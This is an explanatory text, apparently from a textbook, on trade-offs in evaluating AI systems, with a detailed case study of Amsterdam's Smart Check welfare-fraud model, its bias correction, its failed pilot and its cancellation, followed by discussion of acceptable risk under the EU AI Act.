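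The trade-off between accuracy and robustness probably doesn't come from the pictures themselves. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that the closest CIFAR-10 pictures from different categories differ by about 0.21 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard attack can change each value by at most 0.031, so a rule that is both accurate and robust on these pictures must exist, but developers don't yet know how to make a network learn it.

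The trade-off is much weaker for accidental changes, which matter more to most hospitals. *AugMix* (2020), a method that trains networks on mixtures of altered pictures, reduced errors on both corrupted and unaltered photographs. Some drops in accuracy also don't matter to a new buyer. If the X-ray model stops using the scanner mark, its score at the first hospital may fall, but the mark never helped on scanners that don't leave one.

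The supposed trade-off between readability and performance does not hold up well for tables of data. Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven readable models with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), and found no strict trade-off. One type of readable model, the explainable boosting machine, computes

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

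where β is a constant and each f is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the score. A program learns the curves by making many small corrections to one feature at a time, and may add terms for pairs of features. In tests by its developers at Microsoft, it had an AUROC of 0.928 on census incomes, compared with 0.927 for XGBoost, a popular but much less readable method. There is no comparable evidence for X-rays.

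Conflicts between fairness criteria are the most certain of all, because they follow from arithmetic whenever base rates differ and the system makes errors.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to satisfy all three kinds of assessment with one system. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and avoid bias. Investigators can demand applicants' bank statements and visit their homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The Netherlands had also just been through a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

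Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation in 2025, after Amsterdam gave them versions of the model and results by group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical account, and the main article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

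The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The training data had two weaknesses. Deciding which cases had deserved investigation was partly subjective, and more than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving it, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

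The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
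| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but the measure understates the problem for honest applicants. The gap is 4 points on that measure but 18 points among people who needed no investigation.

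### The bias correction

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. In an invented example of the standard method, investigators judged 30 of 50 non-Western applicants and 20 of 50 Western applicants to be worth investigating. The developers give each of those 30 non-Western applicants a weight of 0.83 and each of those 20 Western applicants a weight of 1.25, so that each group has a weighted total of 25. They swap the two weights for applicants who needed no investigation. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted training data, which makes the model less likely to use other features as a substitute for nationality.

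On the trial data, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of wrong flags had grown, as had a gap between parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

### The objections of the Participation Council

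The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city's public description of the system, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, also listed a data protection assessment, an ethical guide and the human rights assessment that the Dutch government had piloted elsewhere.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, disagreed. City staff presented the plan to the Council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the Council called for the project to stop. According to the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, the Council objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, and to variables such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number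 of irregularities was disproportionate. In its letter, the Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

The developers removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. This addressed part of the first objection but left the others largely unanswered. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also pointed out that correcting the results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair results for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular postcode. He thought the city had used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend and had still built something that was "fundamentally a bad idea".

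### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. (The accounts give different dates between spring and late summer.) According to the investigation, the model flagged more applications than the old process but was no better at finding applications that deserved flagging. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

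The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says they did not, in which case any comparison between the model and caseworkers relies on results for different applicants. The investigation's account of the model's performance is more convincing because it gives its measures and results by group, although the city calculated the underlying figures.

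The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 18.3% of them and 15% of the men. That is a relative difference of 22%, but the margin of error on the 3.3-point gap would be about 3.6 points. A pilot of this size could therefore reveal a worrying difference without ruling out chance.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Some of the team wanted another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and city council members agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

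Stopping did not end the bias, because the city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The existing process did not meet the alderman's minimum condition either, which was that the city must be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination.

### Which assessment could have caught which problem

| Problem | Assessment that could catch it |
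|---|---|
| Bias against non-Dutch applicants | Fairness test by group, which did catch it |
| Larger gap for parents | Fairness test on more groups |
| Reversal of the bias | Robustness test with the gap as the target and new applicants as the modifier |
| Too many flags | Robustness test with a realistic share of faulty applications |
| Subjective labels | Independent relabelling of the same cases |
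| Doubtful justification for screening applicants this way | Ethical assessment, in which the Council raised it |

The city could have run the robustness tests before the pilot, for example by correcting the model on applications from some months and measuring the gap in others. This might still have missed changes that appeared only in 2023. The high number of flags was easier to foresee. If a model flags 70% of faulty applications and 30% of sound ones, 70% of its flags are right when half of all applications are faulty. When only 7% are faulty, it flags about a third of all applicants, and only 15% of its flags are right. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this problem but not the reversal of the bias.

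Outsiders could more easily examine which features mattered because the model was readable, and the journalists could calculate a score for an imaginary applicant. But a curve showing how the number of addresses affects the score does not show which groups have many addresses. The city still needed results by group, and even those have limits. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), from the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), concludes that quantitative fairness methods can form part of a test for discrimination but cannot prove or prevent it on their own.

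Before the pilot, Smart Check would probably have received a good weighted score, and it would have met a minimum requirement based on the city's fairness measure. An assurance case would have had to include the claim that results from 2021 and 2022 would hold for applicants in 2023, and a critical reader could have asked for evidence of this.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU treats acceptable risk as if it were trustworthiness. The Act aims to promote trustworthy AI, but its risk management rules for high-risk systems require the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and in AI, Laux and colleagues call this view of trust simplistic, because people's trust also depends on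 things such as their experience of the institution that uses a system. They therefore doubt that the Act will reliably create trust, and warn that people may trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

A defender of the Act can reply that legislators should concentrate on what authorities can check rather than on creating trust, because people sometimes trust the wrong systems. The Act also requires more than acceptable risk. It bans some uses and, for many high-risk systems, requires human oversight, explanations of decisions and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

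This is a good answer to the complaint about trust, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Providers check their own compliance for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for public benefits. In Amsterdam, the officials and consultants who reviewed Smart Check accepted its risks, but the body that represented welfare recipients did not. The Act would give such recipients some information and ways to complain, but would not require a city to stop because they objected.
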